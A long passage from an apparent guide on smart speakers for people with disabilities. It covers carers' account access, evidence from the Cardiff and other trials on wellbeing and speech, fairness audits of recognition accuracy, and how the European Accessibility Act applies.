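A carer who can sign in to the account can correct a wrong number or an expired password in minutes. If the user can't explain why a call failed, the carer can check the request history for a timeout or a misheard name. The carer may also notice repeated calls to a stranger who wants money, or turn off voice purchasing to prevent unwanted orders. For a person who can't recognise fraud, having the speaker may be safe only with this protection.

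Privacy from carers, though, can be much of what makes a speaker valuable. Addlesee and Eshghi describe a resident with multiple sclerosis at a respite care home who used Alexa to turn off the bedroom light without asking anyone, and who called this the first personal autonomy they had regained since the diagnosis. In Griffith University's *Assistive technology in the home is choice and control, it's freedom*, people with physical disabilities associated home technology with less caregiving and more equal relationships with family and friends. A carer who reads every request takes away some of this independence, even with the best intentions. People who know that a carer reads their requests may also stop asking about anything embarrassing.

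A carer's access to the assistant account is most dangerous when the carer is mistreating the user. Whoever controls the account can remove a friend from the contacts, open an unwanted video call or check whether the user has tried to get help. Outsiders may mistake this for conscientious care.

The need to protect the user is a strong reason to give a carer access to the settings, but a much weaker reason to let them routinely read the history. One password often opens both, so the household needs its own rules. The user should hold the account if they can, and the carer should sign in with the user present. The carer can turn off purchases without reading the history, and should open it only to solve a problem that the user knows about. A second trusted person should know who has the password. If there is a specific danger, such as a caller who has already taken money, closer supervision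 may be justified for a time, with a set date to end or review it. A mother's dislike of one of her son's friends doesn't justify closer supervision, and she shouldn't be able to end the friendship by deleting a contact.

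## Judging whether the assistant has helped

A few months after getting a smart speaker, a man may say he loves it, while his support worker thinks he can hardly use it and his score on a wellbeing questionnaire hasn't changed. The first controlled trial of smart speakers for people with intellectual disability found the same mix of results. The researchers also reported that participants' speech became slightly clearer, a surprising result that depends a good deal on the statistical analysis.

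### The Cardiff trial

Innovate Trust, a charity that supports people with intellectual disabilities in South Wales, was introducing smart speakers to its houses in stages, so Smith and colleagues at Cardiff University could compare people who got one immediately with people who had to wait. They recruited 48 adults with mild to moderate intellectual disability from 27 households without a speaker. The charity randomly assigned 14 households to get an Amazon or Google speaker straight away and the other 13 to get one about 12 weeks later. The researchers call the trial semi-randomised because housemates always went into the same group. Otherwise, people on the waiting list could have used a housemate's speaker.

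Forty-four people completed the trial, 22 in each group. A member of the charity's staff demonstrated each speaker and answered questions, and then people could use it as they liked. In their second paper, Smith and colleagues mention that some participants never had voice or video calls set up. The trial was therefore a weak test of calling, the feature most likely to put people in touch with each other.

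A researcher interviewed participants at the start and again about 12 weeks later, asking about their wellbeing and agency, meaning how far they made their own choices and did things for themselves. Support staff answered similar questions about the participants. At the second interview, participants with a speaker also gave their opinion of it, as did 40 people in other households who already had one.

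| Question about the speaker | Users who said yes | Staff who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does it make the user feel better able to do things for themselves? | 80% | 27% |
| Does the user like using it? | 79% | 58% |
| Does the user need help with it? | 27% | 59% |
| Does it frustrate the user? | 25% | 26% |

Six of the 63 users reported using none of its features. "It's just there," one person said.

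Despite the favourable opinions, people with a speaker did not differ significantly from those still waiting for one in agency (p = .60) or wellbeing (p = .74). Staff ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly either (p = .41 and p = .98). These comparisons cover only the trial groups, whereas most of the people who gave opinions were among the 40 who were not randomised.

### How pleased users and flat scores can both be right

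A man who can now turn on the radio from bed can truthfully say that a speaker helps him do things for himself. But the agency questionnaire covered much more of his life, including how well he coped with problems, and a speaker may make little difference to these other areas. If such a questionnaire averages ten answers scored from 0 to 3, and the speaker raises one answer by a full point, his overall score rises by 0.1. If only half the group gains this much and the rest don't change, the group's average rises by 0.05, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in scores.

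The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. With 22 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. Smith and colleagues improved on this by taking people's first scores into account. If first and second scores had a correlation of, say, 0.7, the detectable difference would shrink to about 0.6 standard deviations, which is still more than anyone should expect from a voice assistant. The researchers add that wellbeing tends to stay stable except after major life events, and that participants spent part of the 12 weeks learning to use the device.

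Some of the 80% may have answered favourably out of politeness, because a researcher asked the questions in person and the charity that supplied the speakers also supported the participants in their daily lives. Politeness could also explain why 70% said no when asked whether the speaker frustrated them, which a habit of saying yes could not.

Users and staff may also have meant different things by help. One participant said, "I can ask her things but someone else has to say 'Alexa' first." A support worker would probably count that as needing help, while the participant was proud of the part that worked. Another used the speaker before the staff came, when no one was there to see it. In 19 cases, the staff member who gave the first rating was not available for the second, so the researchers averaged the ratings of two other staff members. Changing raters makes a real improvement harder to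 detect.

Smith and colleagues write that they found no negative consequences of device use. This is hard to reconcile with a quarter of users reporting frustration, mainly because the device misheard them or they forgot the phrasing. These users still tended to like the device overall.

It seems most likely that many people enjoyed their speaker and did a few more things unaided, but that their general agency and wellbeing did not change much. It is much harder to say whether their social lives changed, because the researchers did not count how often participants talked to other people. Some participants talked to the speaker for company, including one who knew that Alexa was a robot.

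### Clearer speech

For their second paper, Smith and colleagues recorded 43 of the participants before and after the 12 weeks. Each person repeated five phrases that people say to a speaker, such as "turn on the light", named five colours and five pictures, and repeated the word "wax", which shares a sound sequence with "Alexa". Twenty-four psychology students, who did not know which participants had a speaker, rated how easy the phrases were to understand, from 1 (completely unintelligible) to 7 (completely intelligible). Another 24 students rated the words.

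| Average change in rating | Speaker at once (21 people) | Waiting (22 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device phrases | +0.36 | +0.11 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated words | +0.13 | +0.02 | 0.11 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p < .001 for the phrases and p < .01 for the words), but they are small. A difference of 0.25 would result if one student in four raised the rating by a point and the others left it unchanged. The gain on unrelated words is smaller still, but it is more relevant to social life, because saying commands such as "turn on the light" more clearly is of little use in conversation with family.

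Such a gain has two plausible explanations. A smart speaker gives people frequent practice, an immediate result when it recognises their words, and no embarrassment when they have to repeat themselves. It also gives housemates and staff something to talk about and help with, and the extra conversation alone could improve speech. Smith and colleagues could not separate the two. The second explanation would be at least as welcome to a household, but if it is correct, a new shared hobby might work just as well.

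### How far to trust the speech result

Random assignment and independent raters make this much better evidence than a relative's impression. However, the rating task differed from everyday listening because the students saw each word or phrase on a screen while they heard it. The researchers chose this because the same few items recurred, and students might have found later recordings easier just because they had learned the list. But an unclear "hat" is easier to make out for someone who is reading "hat", and strangers in everyday conversation don't see the words written down. Since the students saw the words for both groups' recordings, this should not have favoured either group, but it means the higher ratings don't show whether a stranger would understand more.

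The experimenter may have biased the results. The same person read out the phrases for participants to repeat and interviewed them, and so almost certainly learned who had a speaker. An experimenter who expects one group to improve may unintentionally speak more slowly and clearly to that group. This would not have affected the colour and picture tasks, because participants named the colours and pictures without hearing them first.

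The researchers did not log how much people used the speakers, because the recordings would have included housemates and visitors who had not agreed to take part. They therefore can't tell whether people who talked to the device more also improved more. Participants had the device for 8 to 20 weeks, and those who had it longer did not improve significantly more. The correlation between time with the device and improvement was 0.27 for words and −0.23 for phrases.

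The charity also left out people it judged unable to learn to use a speaker because of severe speech or cognitive impairments. This limits the evidence, because the average gain applies only to people the charity expected to manage, and it is also a problem of fairness.

The most serious doubt concerns the statistics. The analysis of the phrases used about 2,000 ratings, but they came from only 43 people:

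43 people × 2 occasions × 24 raters = 2,064 ratings

Smith and colleagues' calculation allows for some people being easier to understand than others, and for some students giving higher ratings. It does not allow for people's speech changing by different amounts for reasons unrelated to the smart speaker. Suppose a woman had a cold on the day of her first recording. All 24 students would hear it, and the calculation would count her recovery as 24 separate pieces of evidence that her speech had improved. Having more raters makes each person's score more precise but can't make up for a small number of people. The p-values therefore probably make the result look more certain than it is.

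A simpler test would give each person a single number, their average change, and compare the 21 people who had a speaker with the 22 who were waiting. The paper doesn't report how much these changes varied from person to person, but it is possible to work out how much variation the result could survive. The difference stays significant at the usual 5% level only if the standard deviation of individual changes is below

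difference / (2.02 × √(1/21 + 1/22))

This limit is about 0.41 points on the seven-point scale for the phrases and about 0.18 for the unrelated words. People's speech can easily vary by a fifth of a point between two days three months apart, so the result for unrelated words may not hold up. The result for phrases could fail too, though it would take a larger variation. The data are public, so another researcher could settle the question quickly. Until someone does, families have little reason to buy a speaker for the sake of clearer speech, though it may be an added benefit of having one.

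### Speech practice by children and people with Parkinson's disease

The Cardiff researchers later followed 11 families of children with speech difficulties, this time collecting activity logs (Makin, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *Smart speakers are an acceptable and feasible speech practice tool for children*). According to Cardiff University's *Smart speakers may help children with speech difficulties* (2025), the children, aged 3 to 10, used the speakers for four to six weeks. They gave 2,138 commands in 311 sessions, about seven per session. Games, jokes and sounds made up 38% of the interactions, and companion-like use 12%. Parents reported that the children spoke more loudly and slowly to the speaker, and were more willing to repeat themselves for it than for a person.

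Listeners rated the children's speech as clearer afterwards, and the children who had used the speaker more improved more. The trial with adults could not examine this link between use and improvement. But Makin and colleagues describe no comparison group, and children of this age may speak more clearly after a month anyway, or feel more at ease at a second recording. Improvement could also have led to more use, because a child whose speech is improving gets more correct responses and so has more reason to keep playing. One parent credited singing along with the speaker, which a child could also do with a radio.

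Many people with Parkinson's disease speak too quietly but feel that they are shouting when their volume is normal. This gives them a particular reason to practise with a smart speaker, because its failure to respond is an external check on their volume. For *Exploring the Perceptions of Voice-Assisted Technology as a Tool for Speech*, Mills, Duffy and colleagues held focus groups in Belfast with seven carers and eight smart-speaker users who had the disease. Participants described speaking louder, slower and more clearly until the right record came on. Some also swore at the device or gave up. One woman's husband would tell her to "tell that thing to do it."

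The researchers did not measure anyone's speech, but one husband raised the most important question for social benefit, which is whether clearer speech to the device carries over to conversation with people. He said his wife raised her voice and spoke slowly to Alexa, but "that doesn't feed through to speaking with me." For example, she did not call for his attention before speaking when he was at the kitchen sink with his back turned. Another carer was more hopeful because the speaker gave her husband a reason to use his voice during the day, when he had few chances to talk until she came home.

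Survey evidence suggests that improvements in being understood by a voice assistant carry over to human conversation only to a limited extent. *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns* (Mills, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) reviews a survey of 290 people with Parkinson's disease by Duffy and colleagues. A quarter said that the device now asked them to repeat themselves less often, but only 10% said the same of other people. About 42% had noticed no change in their speech. About 14% had gained confidence in speaking, while 9% had lost some. These figures are self-reported and come from a single survey, and the device may have asked for fewer repetitions because its software had improved.

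The review found only five relevant studies, and only one of them, the Cardiff speech trial, was a controlled test of whether using an assistant changes speech. Lee Silverman Voice Treatment, the standard speech treatment for Parkinson's disease, has much more evidence behind it. It involves four sessions a week for four weeks with a therapist who corrects the person's volume as they speak, which a smart speaker can't do. A smart speaker often provides no explanation when it fails, so the user may change a way of speaking that people already understood, or drop a regional accent to suit the software. Mills and colleagues advise therapists to check whether the device's recognition matches how well people understand the client in everyday life. They also suggest reconsidering its use if it causes undue frustration or if progress stalls.

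A family can make the same check without equipment. If the man's sister still asks "What?" as often as before, his practice with the smart speaker has not yet helped him talk to her, even if the device now recognizes his speech well.

### Loneliness and wellbeing in other studies

A trial in Hong Kong had results much like those in Cardiff. Lau (2025), in *Efficacy of the Voice-activated Intelligent Personal Assistance (VIPA) intervention on psychosocial well-being*, recruited 48 people with Parkinson's disease and randomly assigned them to an assistant or to their usual care. Those with an assistant got training, written guidance and a support hotline, and Lau asked them to use the assistant ten times a day for eight weeks. They reported averaging 6.2 successful commands a day.

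They did not differ significantly from the usual-care group in loneliness (p = .84), overall mental wellbeing (p = .94) or the main outcome, sense of coherence (p = .36), which is the feeling that life is understandable, manageable and meaningful. They had received more training and encouragement than the people in Cardiff, so poor setup is a less convincing explanation for the lack of effect. But the trial was just as small and could also have missed a modest benefit.

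Positive emotion fell in the group with the assistant compared with the other group, though the difference was no longer significant at a later follow-up. This could be a chance result, since Lau tested many outcomes. But the interviews suggest a possible cause. Some people felt abandoned when they could not get the assistant to talk to them. Others felt that they had regained some control over their illness, and the interviews include a comparison with an electric wheelchair. Lau chose the seven interviewees for their extreme changes in score, so their accounts show how much reactions can differ but not which reaction is typical. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's trial registration, *Voice-activated Intelligent Personal Assistant (VIPA) Intervention for People With Parkinson's Disease*, lists severe voice impairment as grounds for exclusion, and people with that impairment would presumably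 have had this problem more often.

Evidence from older adults who were not selected for a disability is no stronger. *Using Smart Displays to Implement an eHealth System for Older Adults* describes a six-month study of 170 users of a health app. Those who also accepted a smart speaker showed no more improvement in depression than those who declined one. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* describes a 2024 trial by Jones in which loneliness fell more with a video-based assistant than with an audio-based one. This is some reason to consider a device with a screen, but the trial had no comparison group without an assistant, so it can't show whether either version was better than having no assistant.

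The most favourable wellbeing result comes from a study of seven people in residential care who had visual impairments, intellectual disabilities or both. Van Wingerden, Vacaru and colleagues (2023), in *Hey Google! Intelligent personal assistants and well-being in the context of disability*, assessed each person repeatedly over 20 weeks, ten of them with a Google Home. They compared each resident's scores with and without the assistant, rather than averaging across the group.

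The study used a method called nonoverlap of all pairs, which compares each of a person's scores from before they got the speaker with each score from afterwards. If a woman rates her wellbeing in five separate weeks before and five weeks after, there are 25 pairs to compare. If the later score is higher in 20 of them, the result is 80%, whereas about 50% would suggest no change. A single bad week has little effect on the result, and the method can reveal a benefit to one person that a group average would hide. Wellbeing improved meaningfully in five of the seven residents, and all seven rated the experience positively.

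The study took place during COVID-19, which makes the cause of the improvement hard to identify. Care homes had restricted visits in 2020, and *People with intellectual disabilities living in care facilities* cites Dutch research in which adults with mild intellectual disability said they missed seeing family and friends. If visits resumed while a resident had the speaker, the visits could have improved the resident's wellbeing. Residents cut off from visitors might also have valued a speaker far more than they would in an ordinary year. van Wingerden and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to easier access to information and entertainment rather than to more contact with people.

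### What to count at home

A household can borrow the best features of these studies without running a trial. One, from the Dutch study, is to take repeated measurements before the speaker arrives. Two weeks of notes on whom the person talks to and for roughly how long are enough to start with. Nobody can reconstruct these details accurately three months later, after forming an opinion about the speaker.

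A helper can also use a simple version of the Cardiff waiting list at home. If a man wants to phone his sister, Anna, and his brother, and can wait a little for one of them, the helper can add Anna to the contacts first and his brother a month later. If he talks to Anna more often in the first month, and to his brother more often only after his brother is added, the speaker is probably the reason. If he starts talking to both more often at the same time, there may be another cause, such as a family birthday or a new support worker who encourages him to ring people.

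Calls and visits should be counted separately, because a rise in calls can hide a loss of visits. Suppose a man had four phone conversations and two visits in the fortnight before his smart speaker arrived, and ten conversations and two visits in weeks 11 and 12 afterwards, a gain of six contacts. If the visits had stopped, he would still have four more contacts than before, but he might well prefer having fewer calls and keeping the visits, so somebody should ask him.

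The list of measures can be short, because people soon stop keeping long records. The household should pick measures that match the purpose it agreed on and decide in advance what result would count as success.

| Measure | What to record | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts made | Live conversations and visits in a fortnight, and who started them | Calls that nobody answered |
| Games finished | Games started, games finished, and turns the person took without someone else answering | A game that others finished while the person watched |
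| Help needed | Prompts or repeated commands from a helper in every ten requests | Successful requests made when no helper was there |
| Use after three months | Requests for the agreed purpose in week 2 and week 12 | Other people's requests on a shared speaker |
| Being understood by people | How often a relative asks the person to repeat something in a ten-minute chat | A relative who is getting used to the person's speech |
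| Frustration | Requests the person gave up on, and what they say about the speaker in private | A wish to please whoever bought it |

Three months is long enough for much of the novelty to wear off, but a later check is worthwhile because some problems in Senette's nine-month case appeared only once the user had grown confident. The person's own view of the speaker matters as well as the counts. If he plays music on it every day but talks to nobody new, he has gained a pleasure he can control himself, and he should keep the speaker. His loneliness will need another remedy, such as a fixed evening when Anna rings him.

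## Comparing who benefits and deciding what is fair

A family can judge a smart speaker by whether one man talks to his sister more often. A housing charity with 200 tenants, or a company planning an update, has to judge results for many people, and a good average can hide some who gained almost nothing. Benefit is unequal when some groups gain more than others from the same system, and this can remain true even when everyone owns the device.

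### Following each group from owning a device to valuing it

An audit for unequal benefit should begin with everyone who might want to use a voice assistant for the chosen purpose, including people who don't have an assistant. The auditor then counts how many in each group own a device, can usually get it to recognize their speech, finish the task and value the result. In this invented example, 100 people with typical speech and 100 with dysarthria all want to phone relatives by voice.

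| Stage reached | Typical speech | Dysarthria |
|---|---|---|
| Would like to make calls by voice | 100 | 100 |
| Have a device | 70 | 50 |
| Device usually understands them | 66 | 25 |
| Still complete calls after three months | 60 | 20 |
| Value the calls | 55 | 19 |

Someone who interviewed only the regular callers would find that 92% of those with typical speech and 95% of those with dysarthria valued their calls. The speaker would seem to serve both groups equally well, although 55 people with typical speech and only 19 with dysarthria got what they wanted. The counts also help in choosing a remedy. If the charity gave a device to everyone with dysarthria and the same proportion were lost at each later stage, the 19 would become 38, still well short of 55.

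*Exploring the Utility of Digital Voice Assistants for Primary Care Patients* (2025) surveyed 218 patients at University of Michigan clinics and found that 39.0% of those with visual disabilities had never used an assistant, compared with 24.6% of the others. This is surprising, since voice control ought to suit people who can't see a screen well. Unwillingness can't be the whole explanation, because 36 of 63 non-users said they would or might use one in future. The researchers did not account for age when comparing the two groups. They collected the answers between September 2019 and March 2021, so the gap may be different now.

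Each group in an audit should contain people likely to meet the same barrier. "Speech disability" is too broad, since recognisers that transcribe mild dysarthria accurately get most words wrong when it is severe. Even "stuttering" covers different problems. According to *Cripping AI*, people who repeat sounds or words may see more invented text in automatic captions, while voice assistants more often cut off people who block. Researchers commonly trim silences from test recordings, and an auditor using trimmed recordings can't detect those cut-offs.

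Existing labels may also sort people wrongly. People who stutter checked a widely cited collection of stuttered speech and disagreed with the labels in more than a quarter of the clips. They considered breathing, tone and speed, whereas labellers who did not stutter tended to follow fixed rules about what they could hear. An auditor can ask participants what usually goes wrong for them and use their answers alongside a therapist's rating. Dividing participants into more groups leaves fewer people in each, and a percentage means little for a group of six. The auditor can report each person's result instead, provided readers can't identify them.

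### Counting people who gave up or never took part

Dropouts can make an assistant look better than it is. Suppose 50 people succeed with 20% of their requests and another 50 with 60%, for an average of 40%. If 20 people from the less successful half stop using the assistant, the average for the remaining 80 is 45%, although the assistant has not improved for anyone. An auditor should therefore state how many people started and how many remained next to every success rate.

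Comparisons also need to account for people who were never tested, such as those whom the charity in the Cardiff trial judged unable to learn to use a speaker. If researchers test 80 out of 100 people and find a success rate of 45%, the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 36%, if the other 20 would always have failed, to 56%, if they would always have succeeded. When researchers exclude people because of severe speech impairments, the true rate is probably closer to the lower figure.

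Satisfaction scores can also mislead. *Cripping AI* cites the deaf scholar De Meulder, who notes that many deaf people have dealt with poor interpreting all their lives and may regard a signing avatar as one more style to put up with. Similarly, someone used to being misunderstood may rate a smart speaker generously because it misunderstands them less often than strangers do.

### When the average rises and the gap widens

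Suppose a company updates its assistant. For 95% of users, the share of requests that succeed rises from 85% to 97%. For the other 5%, whose speech differs from most of the training recordings, it rises from 40% to 45%. If everyone makes the same number of requests, the average success rates are:

before: 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 40% = 82.75%

after: 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 45% = 94.4%

The company can truthfully announce an improvement of almost 12 points, of which the smaller group's gain contributes a quarter of a point. Whether the update made the assistant less equal depends on the measure:

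| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in success rates | 45 points | 52 points |
| Ratio of success rates | 2.13 | 2.16 |
| Ratio of failure rates | 4 | about 18 |
| Smaller group's share of all failures | 17% | 49% |
| Extra attempts the smaller group needs per success | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The ratio of failure rates rises sharply because the update removed 80% of the larger group's failures but only about 8% of the smaller group's. The ratio of success rates barely changes because both rates rose by roughly an eighth. The difference in attempts per success shrinks, since people in the smaller group now need 2.2 attempts instead of 2.5, assuming that each attempt has the same chance of success. An auditor has to choose the measure before seeing the results, because one who chooses afterwards could support almost any conclusion.

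For social use, failures deserve the most attention. When a request fails in front of the family, the person can lose a turn or a phone call, and the failure is more noticeable if nobody else has to repeat anything. Developers also have a practical reason to look at failures, because about half of those that remain now happen to one user in twenty. A team that wants to reduce failures further will have to improve how the assistant recognizes that group's speech.

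An ordinary test could easily miss all this. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, only about 50 would come from the smaller group, and a measured success rate of 45% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 45%, a tester needs roughly 1,500 requests from that group before the update and another 1,500 afterwards. If a few people supply most of the requests, the tester needs even more. Auditors therefore have to recruit extra people from small groups and weight the results when they calculate the overall average.

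### Five standards of fairness

Suppose the company could have spent the same money on a different update that would have raised the larger group from 85% to 90% and the smaller group from 40% to 80%. The average would have been 89.5%, about five points lower than with the update it chose. Five common ideas of fairness lead to different verdicts on the two options.

| Standard | Chosen update (97% and 45%) | Alternative (90% and 80%) |
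|---|---|---|
| Same product for all | Met | Met |
| Equal accuracy | Not met, 52 points apart | Not met, 10 points apart |
| Equal usefulness | Depends on alternatives to speech | Depends on alternatives to speech |
| Guaranteed minimum, here 75% | Not met | Met |
| Priority to those worst served | Worse option if their gains count about four times as much | Better option on the same condition |

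Selling everyone the same product prevents a company from giving disabled customers an inferior version, but this standard is a poor guide to what customers can do with the product. The old assistant also met it, even though its success rate was 40% for some people.

*Equal accuracy* gives an auditor a clear number to check. However, the company could achieve it by making the assistant worse until everyone succeeded 45% of the time, which would help nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. An accuracy gap is better used as a warning to investigate than as a target.

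*Equal usefulness* concerns what people can do in the end. A woman whose spoken requests succeed 45% of the time could still reach her sister every evening by touching a photograph. This standard also accounts for some people depending on the assistant more than others, as several screen-reader users in Storer's couples did. But usefulness is hard to measure, and people may stop wanting things they have never been able to have.

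A charity could set a *guaranteed minimum*, requiring that calls to chosen relatives go through within two attempts at least nine times in ten, by some method the person can manage. The exact level is partly arbitrary, and the standard does not address inequality above it. Staff might also give up on someone who can't reach the minimum.

*Priority to those worst served* means that an improvement counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. If a point gained by the smaller group counts *w* times as much as a point gained by the larger one, the two updates are worth:

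chosen update: 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 5 × *w*

alternative: 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 40 × *w*

The alternative is better once *w* exceeds 3.8. People will disagree about whether a weight of four is reasonable, but the calculation at least lets them see what they disagree about. With an extremely high weight, the company would have to spend its whole budget on a tiny improvement for one person.

A charity or council will probably find the guaranteed minimum most practical, because it can write the figure into a contract and check it with the home test. Priority is more useful to a developer who has to decide what to improve next.

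### The argument against designing for typical speakers

People who criticise voice assistants often go further and say that designing them for typical speakers wrongs everyone else. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Makers decide whose speech an assistant will handle when they choose its training recordings, silence limit and test users.
2. They can foresee that designing around typical speech will keep some people from using the assistant well, and that these people will miss things that matter, such as phoning relatives unaided or joining a family game.
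3. They could prevent much of this at a reasonable cost.
4. A company that sells a product to the general public owes it to people not to shut them out of important benefits when it can foresee the exclusion and prevent it at a reasonable cost.

If all four premises are true, a company that designs only for typical speakers wrongs the people it leaves out. The first premise is hard to dispute, although makers may not think of their choices as being about disability. In New America's *When Alexa Can't Understand You* (2018), Sean Lewis, a motivational speaker with cerebral palsy, said that developers who don't know a disabled person have no idea how a lack of technology affects people's lives.

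People can have a complaint about how an improvement is divided even if, as in the worked case, every group's success rate went up and the update harmed nobody directly. If a council repaves every street on one side of town and fills a single pothole on the other, residents near the pothole can fairly object. A small gain can also turn into a loss when others change their habits. If a family gives up its landline because the speaker works for nearly everyone, the man who succeeds with it 45% of the time is worse off.

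Another reply is that people with unusual speech can buy special devices, but this is convincing only when the device gives access to the same activity at a similar price. For some of them, a speech-generating device or a set of recorded phrases is better than any smart speaker. But special equipment can be expensive. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), the European Accessibility Act, attributes the high prices of assistive technology to limited competition. A separate device may also exclude its user from a game that everyone else is playing on the speaker. Bitkom's *Anforderungen aus dem Barrierefreiheitsstärkungsgesetz (BFSG)* (2025), a German industry guide to the law that implements the directive, says that a separate route for one disability is not enough, because the usual route has to work for disabled people.

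Recordings of unusual speech are scarce, as makers can also point out, but this is partly a result of earlier design choices. Frank Rudzicz, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told New America that most of the data assistants learn from come from younger users without disabilities. People the device doesn't understand have less reason to use it, so they supply fewer recordings for it to learn from. The Speech Accessibility Project has since shown that companies can help to collect such speech deliberately. Some improvements don't depend on these recordings, such as a longer silence limit, a touch mode or a different wake word. Andy Theyers, who stutters, had trouble with wake words that begin with a vowel, such as "Alexa", and Amazon added "Computer" in 2017.

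Cost is the most serious objection, because the third premise is true of only some changes. If a new pause setting cost $5 million to develop and test, and the company sold 10 million smart speakers, the setting would add 50 cents to the cost of each one. A recogniser for severe dysarthria in a language that few people speak could cost far more per user and still fail. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each change. It gives a company a strong reason to provide adjustable pauses and a way to operate the speaker without speech, but it does not oblige the company to recognise every voice.

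Someone could accept all this and still reject the fourth premise because they think a company owes its customers only an honest description of what they are buying. Even on that view, an advertisement promising that anyone can use an assistant just by speaking would be hard to defend. The premise is a moral claim, so no audit can prove it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have accepted something like it for certain products, though not clearly for smart speakers.

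### Who does the work of adapting

A success rate can rise because the company improved the software or because users worked harder. Whitney Bailey, who has cerebral palsy, told New America that she bought an Echo to call someone without using her hands if she fell. The Echo had trouble understanding her, and repeating commands strained her voice further. If an auditor records three attempts and a successful call only as a success, the results leave out that strain.

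Donating recordings also takes work. In 2018, users of Voiceitt, an app that turns unusual speech into standard speech, needed 30 minutes to three hours to record their own dictionary of phrases. Condado recorded 3 hours and 22 minutes for his personal recogniser. Suppose that much recording raises a person's success rate from 40% to 90%, and each failed attempt wastes eight seconds. The person would save about 11 seconds per successful request and recover the recording time after roughly 1,100 requests. That would take more than three months at ten requests a day, and about three years for someone who makes one call each evening. Such a person may still want to make the recordings to avoid frustration or strain, but a company should not describe the improvement as effortless.

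*Cripping AI* argues that designers should count this kind of effort as labour. "Crip" is a slur that some disabled people have reclaimed, and crip theory questions the idea that there is one normal way for bodies and minds to work. The paper says that earlier work on AI and disability has mostly collected more representative data, included disabled people in design sessions and measured how well systems perform for them. It accepts this as progress but objects that disabled people seldom decide what a system is for or what counts as a correct answer. It also warns that relying too much on personal recordings moves responsibility from companies to users and distracts from more basic changes.

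The dispute over what counts as correct is especially clear with stuttering. Many speech systems treat fluency as the goal, and captioning software often removes repetitions by default. Yet many people who stutter want the option of captions that keep every repetition, because this makes stuttering a normal thing for others to see. Christopher Constantino, a speech therapist who stutters, says pauses and silences "are meaningful and purposeful." A smart speaker that trains people to sound fluent solves the wrong problem for users who share this view, though others may welcome the practice, as several participants in the Google Nest study did. Letting people choose is fairer than requiring them to speak fluently to use the device.

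The paper's remedy is to give people who stutter more control over the recordings. AImpower.org, a non-profit organisation to which the paper's researchers belong, recorded unscripted conversations and spoken commands because these are the situations in which people who stutter most often meet speech technology. Members of the stuttering community or their allies conducted the interviews. People who stutter also helped to write the labelling instructions and checked the labels on their own speech. Working with such recordings can be distressing because confronting one's own stutter may bring up strong emotions, but the researchers report that this approach made contributing rewarding.

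AImpower.org is now investigating how community members could oversee what goes into a dataset and how people label it. This oversight would give them real control only if it included the power to refuse a use, such as an employer screening job applicants by their speech. It would also raise the question of who speaks for the community, since people who stutter disagree about fluency. The evidence so far comes from the researchers' own projects. *Cripping AI* offers good reasons for community control but no direct comparison showing that such control makes an assistant more accurate.

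A company can lighten the burden in simpler ways, such as paying people for recordings that improve its product, accepting a few phrases at a time, and letting users keep their recordings so that they don't have to start again with a new smart speaker. An audit can include the total minutes each group spends recording, repeating and correcting, since two groups with the same success rate may have spent very different amounts of time reaching it.

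### What the law covers

Neither European nor American law gives everyone a general right to a smart speaker that understands them. The legal texts support the reading below, though courts or regulators could disagree.

| | European Accessibility Act | US communications law |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant on a phone or tablet | Very probably covered | Covered for calls and messages |
| Smart speaker used for music or information | Probably not covered | Not covered |
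| Calls and messages through the speaker | Probably covered as a service | Very probably covered |
| Quiz or story game on the speaker | Not covered | Not covered |

### The European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to a fixed list of products and services. *Microenterprise Guidelines on the European Accessibility Act (EAA)* (2025), from Ireland's consumer protection authority, the CCPC, explains that new kinds of product can qualify if they fit one of the definitions, and that makers have to check each part of the definition. Smart speakers are not named on the list, so the act covers them only if they fit a category written with other devices in mind.

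One category is general-purpose computers, which includes phones, tablets and their operating systems. But the European Union excludes specialised computers embedded in consumer electronics, and an Echo without a screen looks like one of these. If so, a Fire tablet running Alexa would have to meet the requirements but the Echo would not. An Echo Show is harder to classify because it has a screen and does more of what a tablet does.

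Another category is interactive equipment used for electronic communications. A smart speaker can process and transmit voice, but the directive's preamble limits the category to equipment that people will foreseeably use *primarily* for communications. Bitkom interprets this as a device's main purpose and gives routers, smartphones and smartwatches as examples. Bird & Bird's *Understanding the impact of the European Accessibility Act on Medical Devices* suggests that devices for remote monitoring or virtual consultations may qualify, so some smart speakers arguably could too. A speaker sold mainly for calling relatives would be more likely to qualify than one sold mainly for music. Equipment whose main purpose is access to television and video is a separate category, which probably includes an Alexa streaming box but not an ordinary Echo.

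Calls are more likely to count, because the act covers electronic communications services as well as equipment. The European telecoms code that defines these services excludes communication that is only a minor feature ancillary to another service. Calling relatives through a speaker seems more substantial than that, but chat inside a game may not be. A covered service must offer real-time text alongside voice. If it offers video calls, it must provide text together with video good enough for sign language. Providers must also make the products used in a covered service accessible, so the rules could apply to a speaker's calling function even if the speaker is not itself a covered product. However, member states must let providers keep using products they already lawfully used for similar services until 28 June 2030.

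Games are not on the list. The rules for online shops may apply to buying a game, but they don't require the game itself to wait for a slow answer or accept a button press.

For a product that is covered, several requirements match the barriers people meet with voice assistants:

| Requirement | Who would benefit |
|---|---|
| Alternatives to speech and vocal input | Someone whose speech the assistant never recognises |
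| Enough time to interact, in flexible amounts | Someone who blocks in the middle of a request |
| Information through more than one sense | Someone who can't hear the reply |
| Connections for assistive technology | Someone who uses a speech-generating device |
| At least one simpler way to operate the product | Someone who can't remember commands |
| Privacy when using accessibility features | Someone who doesn't want others to overhear or read a request |

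None of these sets a word error rate. A maker could comply with a product that doesn't recognise severely dysarthric speech at all, as long as people could operate it another way. The act is therefore much closer to guaranteeing a minimum than to requiring equal accuracy.

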